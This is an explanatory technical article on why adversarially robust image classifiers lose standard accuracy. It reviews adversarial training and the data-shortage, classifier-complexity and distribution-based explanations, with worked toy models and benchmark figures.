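# Why adversarially robust image classifiers lose accuracy: the data, complexity and off-manifold explanations

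## The accuracy cost of robust training and the claim that it is unavoidable

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns pictures to categories from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make the classifier get it wrong. Often a person cannot see the change. Researchers can train classifiers to withstand many such changes, but these robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers do. In 2018 a group at MIT argued that this loss can be inherent in the classification task, so that neither more data nor a better network would remove it. Researchers still disagree about whether this is true for real photographs.

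### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation of why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of the n pixels by ε, in whichever direction pushes the total the wrong way, the total moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Images have many pixels, so the total can change a lot even when ε is small. The paper argues that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a single step of this kind made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

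The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Most research measures it in the ℓ∞ norm, under which ε is the most that any pixel value may change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

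For a classifier f, an image x and its true label y, the two error rates are:

standard error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus these. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the unaltered image is itself one of the permitted x′. Researchers can't try every x′, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack can therefore lower a published figure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a CIFAR-10 model called MeanSparse at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, its standard suite of attacks, and at 73.10% under a different attack that works better against that model.

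The standard recipe for making a network robust is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ within ε of x of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the wrong answer with confidence. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. To approximate the inner part they used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget, works out for each pixel which direction raises the loss, moves every pixel a small step α that way, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed past the limit. Then it repeats:

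x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and Π pulls the altered image back within the budget. For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. An ordinary training update then uses the altered image instead of the original.

All this depends on PGD finding perturbations that are close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. This is decent evidence that gradient-following attacks can't find much worse perturbations, but it doesn't show whether other kinds of attack could.

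### Two gaps

The literature often conflates two quantities that need separate explanations. The accuracy cost is the standard accuracy that a robustly trained model loses relative to a comparable ordinary model. The robustness shortfall is the gap between a single model's standard accuracy and its lower robust accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gives an example of each. It classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, an accuracy cost of 7.9 points. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained version classified 45.8% correctly, so its robustness shortfall was 41.5 points.

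Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write robust error as the sum of standard error and boundary error. Boundary error, which is the same as the robustness shortfall, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. A model can have a robustness shortfall without an accuracy cost, or the reverse. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything has no shortfall, because no attack can change its answer, but its accuracy cost is very large.

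Both gaps widen as the attacker's budget grows. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 against three ℓ∞ budgets. The ordinary version scored 92.20% on unaltered images and below 1% under attack at every budget. The robust versions did as follows, with the two gaps in percentage points:

| Budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy cost | Robustness shortfall |
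|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 2.6 | 19.7 |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 5.7 | 28.8 |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 12.6 | 37.6 |

Tsipras and colleagues also trained on batches that were half unaltered, to test whether robust training lowers standard accuracy only because the network never sees an unaltered image. With a budget of 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about five points and robust accuracy fell by about four, so the mixture mostly exchanged one for the other. Robust training does not lower standard accuracy on every task. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the robust network trained with a budget of 0.1 scored 99.36% on unaltered digits and the ordinary one 99.31%.

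### How large the gaps are now

Papers on robust models rarely report what an ordinary network of the same design would score, so the accuracy cost is hard to look up. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected these figures in July 2026 for 186 robust models from RobustBench, covering four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget. Bunzel subtracted each of four reference accuracies from each robust model's standard accuracy: the best on record for an ordinary model, the median for ordinary models, the best for an ordinary model available in the year the robust model came out, and that of an ordinary model with the same architecture.

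The choice of reference matters a good deal. Against the best ordinary model, robust models on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ trail by 12.0 points on average, but that model scores 99.5% and may differ from them in much besides robust training. The architecture-matched comparison comes closest to the accuracy cost as defined above. For 90 models Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture, and for another 94 used a related architecture as a proxy. The 90 direct matches give these differences, in percentage points:

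| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 | −15.8 to −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 | −7.0 to −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 | −21.5 to −6.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −20.5 to +0.4 |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those of CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection with a thousand classes. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, no robust model matched the accuracy of its ordinary counterpart, even when Bunzel counted the proxies. Under ℓ2, some robust models matched their counterparts and one was 0.4 points more accurate, but only in comparisons with proxies. In a typical case, Bunzel compared a robust WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which has fewer layers and half the width. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably have been more accurate than the robust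 one.

These are rough estimates. Bunzel took the reference accuracies from papers and code repositories and did not retrain the networks, so the estimates reflect differences in training recipe as well as the effect of robustness. Many of the leading robust models were also trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images that the older reference networks did not have, which would tend to make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is.

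The CIFAR-100 proxies seem to contain a mistake as well. Bunzel lists the leading CIFAR-100 model, which has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.34%, which is exactly the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a far easier dataset. The average of −17.5 points that Bunzel reports for all 38 CIFAR-100 models therefore probably overstates the accuracy loss, and the ten direct matches are more reliable.

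The robustness shortfall is larger. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, Bunzel's averages are 87.5% standard and 53.4% robust accuracy, a difference of 34 points. For the best models, the difference is about 20 points. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), reaches 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% and 74.97% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. It does not report results for an ordinarily trained transformer of the same design, so the model's accuracy cost is unknown. On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench model has 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy, a shortfall of more than 32 points.

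Some of the remaining shortfall may come from the altered images rather than the classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that their best model misclassified, and the people misclassified many of them too.

### The claim that the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which high standard accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features, which play the part of pixels:

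- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Take p = 0.95.
- Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, on the order of 1/√d.

Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but averaging them reduces the noise. The average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. With η = 3/√d, the mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that takes the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only x₁.

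An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, which changes its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would under the opposite label, so the averaging classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so the attacker needs to change each weak feature by only 0.06. A change that small cannot flip the sign of x₁, which is +1 or −1.

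The theorem extends this from the averaging classifier to all classifiers. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η its robust accuracy is at most

δp / (1 − p).

The proof rests on a pairing. Take an example in which x₁ agrees with the label, and let the attacker flip the weak features. The result is statistically identical to an unaltered example of the opposite label in which x₁ happens to disagree. The classifier has to treat the two alike, so it can be right about the attacked example only as often as it is wrong about the unaltered one. Write a for its error rate on unaltered examples where x₁ agrees with the label, and b for its error rate where x₁ disagrees. Then:

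standard error = pa + (1 − p)b

accuracy under this attack = pb + (1 − p)a

The classifier does well under attack only if b is large, which means predicting the label x₁ indicates even when that label is wrong. These errors lower its standard accuracy. Since p is at least one half, the second line is at most p/(1 − p) times the first, which gives the bound.

With p = 0.95 and a standard accuracy of 99%, δ is 0.01 and robust accuracy is at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19%. If all of the classifier's 1% error falls on the 5% of examples where x₁ indicates the wrong class, it follows x₁ on a fifth of them. Under attack, it is then right on a fifth of the 95% of examples where x₁ indicates the correct class, or 19% of all examples. If standard accuracy falls to 96%, robust accuracy can be as high as 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, robust accuracy can also reach 95%, because a classifier that always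 follows x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

The proof applies to classifiers of any size or form, however they were obtained, even if the designer had unlimited data or knew the distribution exactly. The accuracy cost on this task therefore comes from the data distribution.

However, the model explains only the loss of standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier on this task leads to the rule "follow x₁", whose robust accuracy equals its standard accuracy. This rule is the best robust classifier in the toy model, and it gives up four or five points of standard accuracy. Real robust models on CIFAR-10 have robust accuracy 20 points or more below their standard accuracy, and the theorem does not explain this gap.

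The result also shows only that some tasks have this property. Such tasks are not hard to construct. Zhang and colleagues gave another, in which x is a number between 0 and 1 and the label alternates on successive intervals of width ε. The perfect classifier has a standard error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because a perturbation of up to ε can always move x into an interval with the opposite label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has standard and robust errors of 50% each.

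Tsipras and colleagues had suggestive evidence from real images. When they trained linear classifiers to tell a handwritten 5 from a 7, the ordinary one put weight on pixels barely correlated with the label, as in the toy model, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. When they varied the amount of training data, they found that adversarial training could raise standard accuracy if examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, but that the robust models fell behind the ordinary ones as the training set grew. This is some evidence against the view that more data will close the gap, but the experiment stopped at the size of the existing datasets. They also acknowledged that the toy task assumes from the outset that no classifier is both robust and very accurate, although people are commonly thought to be both.

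The question has not been settled since. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle and lists the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one of several explanations.

According to three rival explanations, real images do not resemble the toy task. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) pointed to a shortage of data, since training a robust classifier can take far more examples than training an accurate one. Preetum Nakkiran (2019) proposed that classifiers that are both accurate and robust exist for real images but are more complex than the ones in use. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele (2019) traced the conflict between accuracy and robustness to perturbations that move an image outside the set of natural images, and objected that the attacker in the toy model changes the true label.

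## Too little data: Schmidt et al., 2018

A classifier that does well on its training data but badly on new data may have had too few examples to learn from. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, saw this pattern in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their network correctly classified almost all of its training images but only 47% of the test images, which was the best published robust accuracy for that dataset at the time. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87% (the paper calls this figure "error", evidently a slip). On MNIST, the same kind of training gave around 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images.

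The CIFAR-10 network was therefore flexible enough to withstand attacks on its training images, but its robustness did not carry over to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues asked how many more examples it takes to learn a robust classifier than an accurate one.

### The Gaussian model

Their main result concerns an artificial task with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d features:

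x = yθ + σg

Here θ is a fixed vector unknown to the learner, g is a vector of d independent standard normal values, and σ sets the amount of noise. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical feature has a mean of magnitude about 1. The interesting case is σ on the order of d^(1/4), where each feature is mostly noise but there are enough features to predict the label accurately when combined.

Schmidt and colleagues proved three things about this task:

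- One training example is enough, with high probability, for a standard error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as a vector of weights w, and classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x.
- For a robust error of at most 1%, it is enough to average about ε²√d such examples, up to a constant factor. This holds for budgets up to 1/4. If the budget is very small, below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough here too.
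- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that always gives the same answer does about as well.

For a fixed perturbation budget, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as √d, while one example is enough for accuracy at any d.

The lower bound is an average over many possible values of θ, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its exact form, for n training examples, is

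expected robust error ≥ ½ · Pr[ √(n / (σ² + n)) · max|vᵢ| ≤ ε ]

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard normal values.

The proof uses the distribution of a new example given n training examples. Let z be the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The best estimate of θ is m = z · n/(σ² + n). Given the training data, a new example of class +1 comes from a normal distribution centred on m, and one of class −1 from a distribution of the same shape centred on −m. When n is small, every entry of m is small. If none is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from each example of class +1 and add m to each example of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier built from the sample can do better than chance. The entries of m are normal with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), which gives the formula.

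This attack needs only one shift per class and works against every learning algorithm, which may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. In the Gaussian model, the attack works only because the learner has too little data to estimate θ accurately, so it fails when there is enough data. This differs from the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attacker can make the classes look alike even to someone who knows the distribution exactly.

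### A worked example

With d = 10⁸, σ = 60 and ε = 0.75, the learner's weights after one training example are w = θ + 60g, so the noise is about 60 times as large as the signal. For a new, unaltered example of class +1, w·x has a mean of about 10⁸ and a standard deviation of about 3.6 × 10⁷. The mean is 2.8 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is wrong about 0.3% of the time. The noise in the weights does little harm because it is unrelated to the noise in the new example, so their products mostly cancel when summed over the coordinates.

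An attacker can shift every feature by 0.75 against the sign of its weight, so the effects of all the noisy weights add up. This changes w·x by about 3.6 × 10⁹, which is 36 times the signal.

The lower bound limits how much better a cleverer algorithm with more examples could do. With n = 50, √(n/(σ² + n)) is √(50/3650), or 0.117. The bound is half the probability that none of 10⁸ standard normal values exceeds 0.75/0.117 = 6.41 in absolute value. Each has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of doing so, so the chance that at least one does is about 1.5%. Every algorithm therefore has an expected robust error of at least 49%.

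Someone who knew θ could still build a very good robust classifier by using θ as the weights. The signal would again be about 10⁸, and the attacker could remove only about 6 × 10⁷ of it. The remainder would be 67 standard deviations above zero, so the robust error would be negligible.

The bound is not tight in this example. It falls almost to zero by n = 70, while simple averaging needs about 2,200 examples to bring the robust error below 1%. The theorem does not show how well the best algorithm could do with between 70 and 2,200 examples.

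### Experiments on real images

Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show what happens when data is plentiful. They kept the classes balanced, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones. For each subset and attack budget, they reported the best result from networks trained with different budgets and, on SVHN, networks of different sizes.

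Schmidt et al. measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few to show where robust accuracy would level off.

These results fit the theory, but they do not show that the Gaussian model describes photographs. Schmidt and colleagues noted that real images may contain much less noise and a network with the right assumptions built in could need less data. The need for extra examples also depends on the type of data. In a second model, where every feature takes one of two values, rounding the features removes that need.

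### Does more data reduce the accuracy cost?

The theorem explains why classifiers fall short on robustness, but not why robust training lowers standard accuracy. In the subsampling experiments too, ordinary training usually gave the best standard accuracy.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, tested whether a shortage of data also causes this loss of standard accuracy. They trained ordinary and robust networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, and found that the difference in standard accuracy shrank as the subsets grew. They extrapolated that enough data would eliminate the difference. This is a large extrapolation, because a difference remained with the full dataset and the usual budget, 8/255, is twice the largest they tested.

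Raghunathan and colleagues' result also conflicts with that of Tsipras and colleagues, who found that robust models fell further behind standard ones as the training set grew. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the robust network was more accurate than the standard one at small sample sizes, and that the gap narrowed as data increased. They attributed the disagreement on MNIST to a different initialisation, which made their training work better.

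They also built an example of how a shortage of data could make robust training less accurate than ordinary training. The task is to predict a number from an input x, and the true function is a staircase that is flat around each whole number and jumps in between. Almost all the inputs are exact whole numbers, where the staircase coincides with a straight line. With few examples, ordinary training finds the line, which gives nearly correct predictions even at whole numbers missing from the training set. Robust training has to fit a flat step around every training point. It produces a staircase, like the true function, but with only 40 examples the steps are in the wrong places wherever data is missing. With 25,000 examples, the robust predictor is close to the true function and slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

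*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, gives a smaller example. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of three features, in which the first has a true weight of 1 and the second a true weight of 0. The only training example involves just the third feature. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first two to zero. Now add a correctly labelled example in which the first two features are both 1 and the third is 0. The learner now sets the first two weights to ½ each. The first weight is closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong. If the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's, the average error on new data goes up. Extra examples can therefore make a classifier worse even if every label is correct, when there are too few of them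 to determine all the weights.

More data does not always help, however. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied a version of the Gaussian model in which every feature has the same mean μ. They compared how ordinary and robust linear classifiers perform on unaltered data:

- If ε is smaller than μ, the gap between them first widens as data is added and later shrinks to zero. The closer ε is to μ, the longer the widening lasts, and there is no upper limit.
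- If ε is larger than μ, every additional example widens the gap.

In the second case, the attacker can reverse what any feature indicates, so a robust classifier should ignore all of them. With few examples, some features look stronger than they are, and robust training keeps them. With more data, it drops them, and standard accuracy falls. The toy task of Tsipras and colleagues is similar, because its attacker can change each weak feature by at least twice its mean.

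*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studied how the amount of training data affects a robust classifier's loss on unaltered data. More training data always lowered this loss when the attacker was weak, but eventually raised it when the attacker was strong. At some strengths in between, the loss fell, rose and fell again as training data increased.

Both papers used a loss that measures how far w·x falls on the correct side of zero, so a higher loss need not mean more mistakes. But Min and colleagues also proved, for a two-dimensional toy problem scored by mistakes, that more data always hurts when the budget is large. These theorems rule out any general guarantee that more data will remove the drop in accuracy. For photographs, whether more data helps depends on how large a budget such as 8/255 is compared with the features that classifiers use,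 which the theorems do not establish.

### Unlabelled data

Much of the extra data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error much as Zhang and colleagues had, but they replaced boundary error with a count of all inputs whose prediction changes under some perturbation within the budget, whether or not the original prediction is correct. This count doesn't depend on the true labels, so a learner can reduce it using unlabelled inputs.

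For the Gaussian model, Zhai and colleagues proved that one labelled example and on the order of d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, with budgets up to ½. The learner finds the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most, which is approximately θ or −θ, and uses the labelled example to choose between the two. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reduced the number of unlabelled examples to about ε²√d, which matches the labelled requirement of Schmidt and colleagues up to a constant. Their method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled data, and then applies adversarial training to both sets together.

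On real images, the benefit of unlabelled data varied. Zhai and colleagues kept the labels of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed those of the other 40,000. Adding the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 37.5% to 42.5%, but hardly changed standard accuracy. With all 50,000 images labelled, robust accuracy was 50.0%, so the unlabelled images gave about two-fifths of the gain that labelled ones did. Carmon and colleagues had better results on SVHN, where 531,000 extra unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points and restoring their labels added at most one more point.

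For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 similar images from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. This gives a more direct test of whether data removes the accuracy cost, because they also trained an ordinary classifier on the enlarged dataset:

| Training | Images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, method of Zhang and colleagues | 50,000 labelled | 84.9% | 55.4% |
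| Robust self-training | the same plus 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | the same plus 500,000 unlabelled | 96.4% | 0% |

Training on eleven times as many images raised the robust model's standard accuracy by about five points and its robust accuracy by about seven. It was still 6.7 points less accurate than an ordinary model trained on the same images, and its robustness shortfall was still 27 points. More data helps with both gaps, but eleven times as much was far from enough to eliminate either.

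The extra images also have to resemble the original ones. An early group found that 500,000 additional images gave worse results on CIFAR-10 than 200,000, probably because the images beyond the first 200,000 fitted the ten classes less well. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) later reported that the same increase raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points. The 2024 scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues cover much larger amounts of synthetic data.

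### Worst-case bounds from 2026

Two theorems from 2026 seem at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Both concern the number of examples needed to learn from a given class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, when the data may follow any distribution. For ordinary learning, this number depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. If some member of the class makes no errors, a learner needs on the order of

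(V + log(1/δ)) / r

examples to reach an error of at most r with probability 1 − δ, where V is the VC dimension.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that the same number of examples is enough to keep robust error at or below r, for any set of perturbations the attacker may use, if some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. The best previous bound was exponential in V. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result and extended it to classes where every classifier makes some robust errors. For those classes too, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, when each is measured on its own worst-case distribution.

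Learning in the Gaussian model takes far fewer examples than learning on the worst distribution. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of about d, so the theorems guarantee success with on the order of d examples, with or without an attacker. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d. In the worked example above, these numbers are 1 and about 2,200, while the worst-case guarantee requires on the order of 10⁸. Robust learning can therefore need many more examples than ordinary learning on a particular distribution, even though robustness adds nothing in the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri also contrast their result with the increase that Schmidt and colleagues found for a specific distribution. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues asked whether order d examples would be enough to learn linear classifiers under attack, and the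 new theorems imply that they are.

The learners in these theorems train many robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and take a majority vote. Each classifier may be wrong at some permitted perturbation of nearly every new input, but different classifiers tend to be wrong at different perturbations, so the majority is usually right at all of them. The resulting classifier need not belong to the original class. A majority vote of linear classifiers, for example, is generally not linear. Some freedom to go outside the class is necessary, because Montasser, Hanneke and Nathan Srebro showed in 2019 that for some classes with a VC dimension of just 1, no learner restricted to the class can succeed, however much data it has. Adversarial training normally produces a single network of a fixed design, so the new guarantees do not apply to it. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes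 among adversarially trained networks would be more robust on new images.

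## Classifiers that are too simple: Nakkiran, 2019

More data cannot help a learner whose classifiers are all too simple to be robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposed this as a reason why robust models lose accuracy. The argument starts from people, who seem to classify images both accurately and robustly. Nakkiran therefore assumed that classifiers with both properties exist, and rejected the suggestion of Tsipras and colleagues that the task itself may rule them out. Training could still fail to find such a classifier for three reasons:

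- (A) Learning it takes more examples than learning an ordinary accurate classifier.
- (B) Learning it takes more computation.
- (C) The robust classifier is itself more complex, so that, for example, only a larger network can represent it.

Schmidt and colleagues had proposed (A). Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn had proposed (B), using an artificial task that no learner can solve robustly in a practical amount of time under standard cryptographic assumptions. Nakkiran's examples concern (C), which is about classifiers themselves, not how they are learned. The hypotheses can overlap. If the usual training methods find only simple functions, even in a very large network, then both (B) and (C) apply.

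### Weak features that rounding can protect

Nakkiran's first example has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d coordinates, and each coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The "simple" classifiers are the linear ones.

With d = 100,000 and a mean of 0.02y for each coordinate, the plain sum of the coordinates has a mean of 2,000y and a standard deviation of about 316. (Nakkiran writes 0.01 instead of 0.02, which changes only the constants.) The mean is 6.3 standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the sum is wrong about once in eight billion examples. Random noise has little effect: if every coordinate moves by a random amount between −½ and ½, the mean stays the same and the standard deviation rises only to 329. But an attacker with ε = ½ can push all the coordinates in the same direction, which shifts the sum by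 50,000, or 25 times its mean.

A classifier can defend against the attack by rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding them. A coordinate that started at +1 is still at least ½ after the attack, so it rounds back to +1. Rounding undoes every perturbation with ε below 1, so the classifier is exactly as accurate under attack as without one. The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness exists only for the linear classifiers.

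The conflict appears as soon as a linear classifier uses more than one coordinate. These are the error rates of classifiers that add up a few coordinates with equal weights, against an attacker with ε = ½:

| Coordinates used | Standard loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.485 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.481 | 0.800 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.931 |
| 101 | 0.420 | above 0.999 |

A shift of ½ cannot change the sign of a single coordinate. With three coordinates, the attacker can move the sum by 1.5, so the classifier stays correct only if all three agree with the label, which happens with probability 0.51³, or about 0.133. With five, four agreeing coordinates are enough, and the loss falls slightly. In general, more than three-quarters of the coordinates must agree with the label, which becomes very unlikely as the number of coordinates grows.

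Nakkiran's Theorem 2 puts a limit on this exchange. For every ε between 0.01 and 1 there is a constant γ such that, for any number of coordinates,

adversarial loss + (standard loss)^γ ≥ 1

The proof compares two exponential rates. A classifier that uses k coordinates is wrong whenever all k disagree with the label, so its standard loss is at least 0.49^k. Its probability of classifying correctly under attack also shrinks exponentially in k, and γ is the ratio of the two rates. At ε = ½, γ is about 0.16. A standard loss of 1% then implies an adversarial loss of at least 52%, and the sum of all 100,000 coordinates has an adversarial loss of at least 97%.

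The theorem covers only classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, Nakkiran proved only that the adversarial loss stays above a constant, about 0.11 at ε = ½.

In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features are continuous, so a shifted value looks like any other and no classifier can undo the attack. In Nakkiran's task, the legitimate values are too far apart for the attacker to shift one to another.

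### The Bernoulli model

Schmidt and colleagues had already studied almost the same distribution, but their learner has to discover which sign each coordinate tends to have in each class. In their Bernoulli model, one class has a pattern θ of +1s and −1s, and the other has the opposite pattern. Each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. Nakkiran's task is the case where τ = 0.01 and θ is all +1s.

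Suppose d = 10⁸ and τ = 0.01, and the learner uses a single training example, multiplied by its label, as the weights. On a new example, the weighted sum has a mean of 40,000 toward the correct label and a standard deviation of about 10,000, so the classifier is wrong about three times in 100,000. But an attacker can cancel the mean by moving every coordinate by 0.0004. With enough data to know θ exactly, a linear classifier could withstand changes of nearly 0.02 per coordinate. If the learner instead replaces each input coordinate with its sign, the single-example classifier withstands any change below 1 per coordinate.

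The general theorems similarly show that linear classifiers need at least on the order of ε²d / log d examples to be robust, and that if ε is above 3τ, no linear classifier is robust, however much data there is. When τ is near the smallest value at which one example is enough for accuracy, and ε is as large as a linear classifier can handle, the classifier needs roughly √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The Gaussian model has a similar requirement, but there it applies to every kind of classifier, while in the Bernoulli model it disappears once the classifier can threshold its inputs. So when a learner fails because its classifiers are too simple, it can look as if it had too little data.

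Schmidt and colleagues tried thresholding on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. They replaced the first layer of the network with two fixed filters. One outputs zero for every pixel within ε of black, and the other outputs zero for every pixel except those within ε of white. With these filters, networks needed far fewer images to reach good robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, adding the filters gave nearly the best robustness then known, with no other change to the network or the training algorithm.

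This result counts against (C) if complexity means size. As Schmidt and colleagues pointed out, the original network could have learned the filters itself, and hard-coding them only reduced its capacity. The network became more robust because it had the right structure for the data. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

### An easy feature that hides a hard function

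Rounding is a very small addition to a linear classifier, so Nakkiran gave a second example in which robustness takes exponentially more computation. The input contains a string z of m random bits, and the label is g(z), where predicting g noticeably better than by guessing takes any algorithm time exponential in m. A randomly chosen function has this property. The input also contains an extra coordinate equal to ε·g(z).

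An ordinary classifier can read the label off the extra coordinate and never make a mistake. An attacker with budget ε can erase that coordinate, and then the only way to find the label is to compute g(z). If ε is below ½, rounding still recovers the bits of z, so a classifier that computes g is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. But any classifier that runs in less than exponential time is wrong on about half of the attacked inputs. For a random g on 100 bits, the obvious way to compute g is with a lookup table of about 10³⁰ entries.

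The extra coordinate stands out in this version, so Nakkiran also gave a second version in which every coordinate looks uniformly random on its own. The second version encodes each bit in the difference between two random-looking numbers and repeats the easy feature m times. The repetition makes the easy classifier resistant to random noise, as real networks are, but it remains just as vulnerable to adversarial attack.

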